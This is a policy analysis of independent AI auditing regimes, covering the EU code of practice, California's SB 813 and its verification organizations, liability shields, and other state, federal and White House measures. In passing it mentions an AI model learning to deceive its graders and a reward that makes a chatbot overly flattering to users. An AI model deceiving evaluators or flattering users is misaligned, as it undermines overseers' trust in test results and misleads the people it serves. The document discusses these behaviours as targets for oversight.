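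The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides for routine outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For models that could cause harm on a very large scale, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test for risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. After release, signatories must also give some evaluators free access to the most capable version, its raw reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. METR's reviewers lacked comparable access in their October review of Anthropic.

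A signatory may skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. The first relies on the developer's comparison of two of its own models, and an outside check would be most useful there.

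External evaluators under the code look for severe dangers such as loss of control, so they might discover that a model has learned to deceive its graders. They would have little reason to investigate a reward that makes a chatbot slightly too flattering to hundreds of millions of people, unless the effect amounted to large-scale manipulation.

Following the code also gives a developer less legal protection than following an official standard, because the code creates no presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards for general-purpose models.

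### Inspection on the TÜV model

One weakness of these arrangements is that assessors often depend on the companies they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a remedy modelled on the origins of TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want AI developers to set up an equivalent before a comparable disaster happens.

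Leading developers would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company could not reward a lenient one with more work. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. At OpenAI's customer prices, even the smallest contribution would cover the computing for 25 investigations like METR's study of the Hugging Face incident.

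The fund would probably make assessors more independent, but it would not give them a standard for judging objectives. Judging objectives was easier for boiler inspectors because owners, workers and neighbours all agreed that a boiler should not explode. Koivula and Tlaie call for standards on methods and on how much evidence is enough, but an assessor could meet both and still have no basis for deciding whether hiring software should maximise how long new hires stay.

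The boiler association both inspected and insured boilers, so a missed crack could cost it money. The fund Koivula and Tlaie propose would pay for assessments but would not compensate victims. They hope insurers will later offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, but recognise that this is harder for AI because one failure could affect many countries at once. Until insurers can price that risk, an assessor paid by the fund would have less to lose from missing a danger than the boiler association did.

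## California's law on independent verification organizations

Under Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, California will designate some AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). No company has to hire one. The EU AI Act lists requirements that assessors check AI systems against, but the California law does not set out what a system must achieve to pass.

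The bill Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025 would have let defendants use a certificate to defeat most claims for harm caused by a certified AI system. McNerney gave up that protection in stages, and the certificate's legal effect changed with each version.

### A certificate that defeats a lawsuit

Under the 2025 bill, California's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. A certificate from one of them would have been an affirmative defence, a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. The defence would have covered personal injury and property damage, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this defence a "certification shield".

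Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, sponsored the bill. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that lawmakers lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI and that such rules cannot keep up with the technology. Under Fathom's proposal, the government would choose the outcomes it wants, such as a level of risk, with public feedback. Expert bodies would work out how to test for those outcomes, and companies would volunteer for testing because a certificate would bring benefits, such as protection from lawsuits.

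Fathom also had an interest in the result. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, Fathom thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers.

The committee's analysis strongly criticised the shield. In its main example, a developer gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from either company. Companies would also have a reason not to look for problems, since ignorance would help them show that the harm was not intentional. The certifier could lose its designation but faced no other penalty under the bill. Because the defence was not limited to developers, a careless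 certifier might have tried to use its own certificate as a defence against the family's claim.

Three advocacy groups pointed out that a developer would keep its protection even while the attorney general was removing its certifier's designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and have a stake in their right to sue, made the more basic objection that the protection would matter most when a certifier's standards were bad. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed sensible industry standards, so a developer that followed good ones could cite them in court without any new defence.

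Trade associations opposed the bill too, although the shield would have protected many of their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning. TechNet, which represents technology companies, preferred to build on established standards bodies such as ISO.

### From a defence to a piece of evidence

In response, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts until someone produces evidence against it. The bill then stalled. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom planned to bring it back in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces each version of the bill, shows that the next version had no legal protection. The clause that became law was one of several amendments McNerney accepted in July 2026, which are described in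 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

| Version | Legal effect of a certificate or audit | What the pedestrian's family could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats a claim against any defendant, except for intentional misconduct | Recover only by proving that a company meant to cause harm |
| Amendments of April 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Sue the fleet company as usual, and sue the developer with evidence of carelessness |
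| Law of September 2026 | Is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Sue both companies, either of which could cite the audit |

The first of these changes removed most of the legal protection. A claimant who alleges carelessness normally has to prove it anyway, and any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could have overcome it. The final clause probably changes even less, because a court would likely consider a competent audit relevant even without that clause. An audit can also hurt the developer if it reported a fault that the developer did not fix, since the family's lawyer would want the jury to see the report.

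### Whether a shield can help victims

The shield's supporters were right that developers may need a reward for seeking review. Suppose an AI system causes $20 million of harm a year, but the developer pays only $5 million in damages because most victims never sue or cannot prove their case. An audit and the resulting repairs would cost $3 million and halve the harm.

Without a shield, the developer would pay $5.5 million if it did the audit, made up of $3 million for the audit and repairs and $2.5 million in damages, so it would save money by skipping the audit. With a full shield, it would pay only the $3 million, so it would do the audit, and the harm would fall to $10 million. Victims would receive no compensation, but as a group they would bear $10 million of losses instead of $15 million.

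The result depends on a good audit. If a lax certifier's audit prevents nothing, victims bear the full $20 million. The shield also removes the developer's reason to keep improving. A later repair that costs $100,000 and prevents $1 million of harm would save an unshielded developer $250,000 in damages but save a shielded one nothing.

A partial shield could avoid this second problem. If a certificate halved the damages, the developer in the example would pay $4.25 million with the audit and $5 million without it. The later repair would still save the developer $125,000, more than the repair costs. No version of SB 813 included a partial shield, which would still leave victims worse off if the certifier were lax.

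The 2025 bill had few safeguards against lax certifiers. Each certifier would have written its own plan, which the attorney general could reject but not modify, and audited its own independence. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Because the certifiers were so untested, the Legislature was right to drop the liability shield. Without it, developers have mostly commercial reasons to seek an audit, such as winning the trust of customers and government buyers.

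### What the state must do by 2028

The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. Its members would have included representatives of AI companies, workers and civil society. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Legislature later removed the commission and gave a smaller job to the state's Government Operations Agency.

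The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, what applicants have to submit, the criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It will consult labour and consumer groups only "as appropriate", so people affected by AI systems have a weaker position than pilots' unions had on the ACAS X committees.

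An applicant must show that it is competent and give the agency enough information to judge it against the criteria. The criteria must cover technical staff, the ability to assess risks, conflicts of interest, and independence from the companies the applicant assesses. The applicant must also submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

Once designated, an IVO must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any changes to its governance and funding. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must explain the redactions where it safely can and keep the original for five years. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law takes effect on 1 January, but the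 Legislature may not see an IVO's report until 2029 if the agency needs until its deadline.

### How an IVO gets paid and how it can lose its status

A summer 2026 draft of the bill barred IVOs from any financial dependence on the companies they assess. The final law lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from a company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

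This prevents a client from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO can still hope that one will bring more work. Suppose a client pays an IVO $1 million a year, and has a 90% chance of returning after a favourable report but only a 50% chance after a critical one. The favourable report is then worth $400,000 more in expected fees the following year, even though the contract doesn't tie payment to results.

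The agency could limit this through its criteria, for example by capping the share of an IVO's income that comes from one client. The law allows such a cap because it requires an IVO to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. An IVO also must not depend operationally on the company it assesses. The agency will have to decide whether that rules out free computing of the kind OpenAI supplied to METR.

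The procedures for removing an IVO must take account of six problems:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The 2025 bill also listed significant harm caused by a certified system as a ground. Leaving it out is defensible, since even a careful auditor will sometimes approve a system that later hurts someone. But if several systems approved by one auditor caused similar harm, that would be good evidence that the auditor's methods did not work, and the agency should treat it as a question of competence.

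The law does not mention an IVO's own liability to victims, so victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law, as the man injured by the exploding fire extinguisher did.

### Risks, compliance and objectives

Two definitions in the law determine what an IVO is for. An IVO has expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in identifying metrics and methods for doing so. A "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Neither definition includes judging whether the system has the right objective. (They also fit together badly. An IVO must be an AI auditor, which the law defines as someone who conducts covered audits, but another clause says an IVO need not audit legal compliance in order to register.)

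Earlier drafts came closer to addressing objectives. One required applicants to propose their own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements of whether it "produces beneficial outcomes". That would have let private certifiers decide how much harm the public should accept. Under the June 2026 version, the test was instead whether an IVO could verify that a system's risk was appropriate, given its purpose, the people it affected, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The Legislature deleted this test, which an IVO could have used to reject the delivery vans' reward, under which one crash every 20 km is acceptable.

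An IVO can still examine a reward function under the final law. Applicants propose their own methods, so one could propose the checks that Knox and colleagues devised for driving rewards. The crash rate that a reward function treats as acceptable is a fact about risk, so an IVO could report it. For the video app, it could measure how often people watch for longer than they intended. But it would have no standard for deciding how many crashes or how much unintended viewing is too much, unless a working group identified one. Fathom wanted the government to set such standards, but the final law does not require any public body to do so.

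Supporters of the law do not necessarily expect AI auditors to do more than verify safety protocols and legal compliance. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the work this way and compares the auditors to accounting firms.

Letting IVO applicants choose their own metrics makes sense while nobody knows which ones work, because different IVOs can try different approaches. But it also lets an IVO choose metrics on which its clients do well. Two IVOs could each follow the methods in their applications and reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Their annual reports would help outsiders compare methods but not outcomes. The 2025 bill would have required certifiers to publish their aggregated results, but the final law does not.

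### A registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's first draft of the bill would have enrolled auditors to carry out audits required by other laws and given companies a place to find them. The registry covers AI auditors generally, whereas IVO status is meant to identify those with particular expertise in assessing risk.

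Companies can use registration to see which auditors have accepted professional rules, but not to judge the quality of a particular audit. Registered auditors also had little work. According to the Assembly committee, as of July 2026 California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, despite many attempts. An early version of Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, would have required annual audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

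The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" when they opposed the registry. The committee took this as evidence that audit mandates had failed mainly because no framework existed for deciding who could audit and by what standards. On that reasoning, California is right to organise auditors before it requires audits. However, voluntary demand may be too small for auditors to gain much experience in the meantime.

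### Testing a system that keeps changing

The Senate committee also objected that "no certification process can anticipate all potential risks" of systems that keep learning and operate in open-ended settings. This objection would apply even to an excellent certifier.

Even if a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests, an auditor can rule out only failure rates above 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At ten million conversations a day, that allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. Some users will also do things that no tester thought of, and retraining the model can make the results out of date.

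This rules out a certificate that guarantees safety indefinitely, but it is a weaker objection to a certificate that covers a single version and lapses when that version changes. The 2025 bill required certifiers to set how long each certificate would last and specify which updates would require a new one. A later draft also required them to monitor systems that developers had modified after certification. The final law contains neither rule. A developer could truthfully advertise an audit of a model it has since replaced, and a court would have to decide how relevant the old audit was to the new model.

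Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, similarly complains that legislation becomes outdated almost as soon as it passes. SB 813 is less likely than most laws to have this problem because it does not prescribe any tests and the agency must keep its criteria up to date. Because of that flexibility, however, nobody yet knows what an IVO's approval will mean.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) suggests that useful assessment has to examine the most important causes of risk, cover the harms that affect people most, and avoid protecting AI companies more than the public. The center, a digital rights nonprofit, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

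SB 813 meets the last of these conditions better than it did in 2025 because it no longer contains a shield. Whether it meets the other two will depend partly on the companies that pay for audits, since they can leave out anything they don't want examined. The agency could help by setting a minimum scope, but it would first need some agreement about which risks matter, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little such agreement. It adds that evaluators still find it very hard to design tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

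### Compulsory audits in other states and in Congress

California avoided requiring independent audits, but Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in May 2026 that does. Senate Bill 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, and the lead auditor must sign the report. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly means writing, publishing and following its own safety framework. A developer could therefore pass with a badly chosen reward if its framework did not address the choice.

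In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because companies have most of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check. The report lists Illinois and New York as having adopted similar frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that acting too early could lock in rules that do not work, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Evidence from disclosures and incident reports should help lawmakers with this dilemma, but the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

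TechNet has warned of a patchwork of state rules. Ohio has separate IVO proposals, and Connecticut has a pilot programme. Members of Congress have proposed national rules. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, a federal centre would have licensed IVOs, and the largest developers would have had to hire one twice a year. The centre could have passed an IVO's findings to the US attorney general for enforcement, which California's agency has no duty to do.

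In July a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft. It would set uniform standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and developers' duties would vary with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Act has not become law.

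A federal mandate would create demand for auditors without giving them methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem with OpenAI's proposed federal framework. The framework's most important requirements, including third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist, so lawmakers would have to get those methods developed before they could enforce the rest.

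### The White House accord

Meanwhile, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with four voluntary commitments. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company would set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and create a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will later become law.

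Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism is fair. California's law at least requires the agency to write criteria on all three points, although a company that signed the accord does not have to choose an auditor who meets them.

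According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in early December that each must hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before those standards are due and a year before California has to publish its criteria for IVOs. They have no deadline for finishing.
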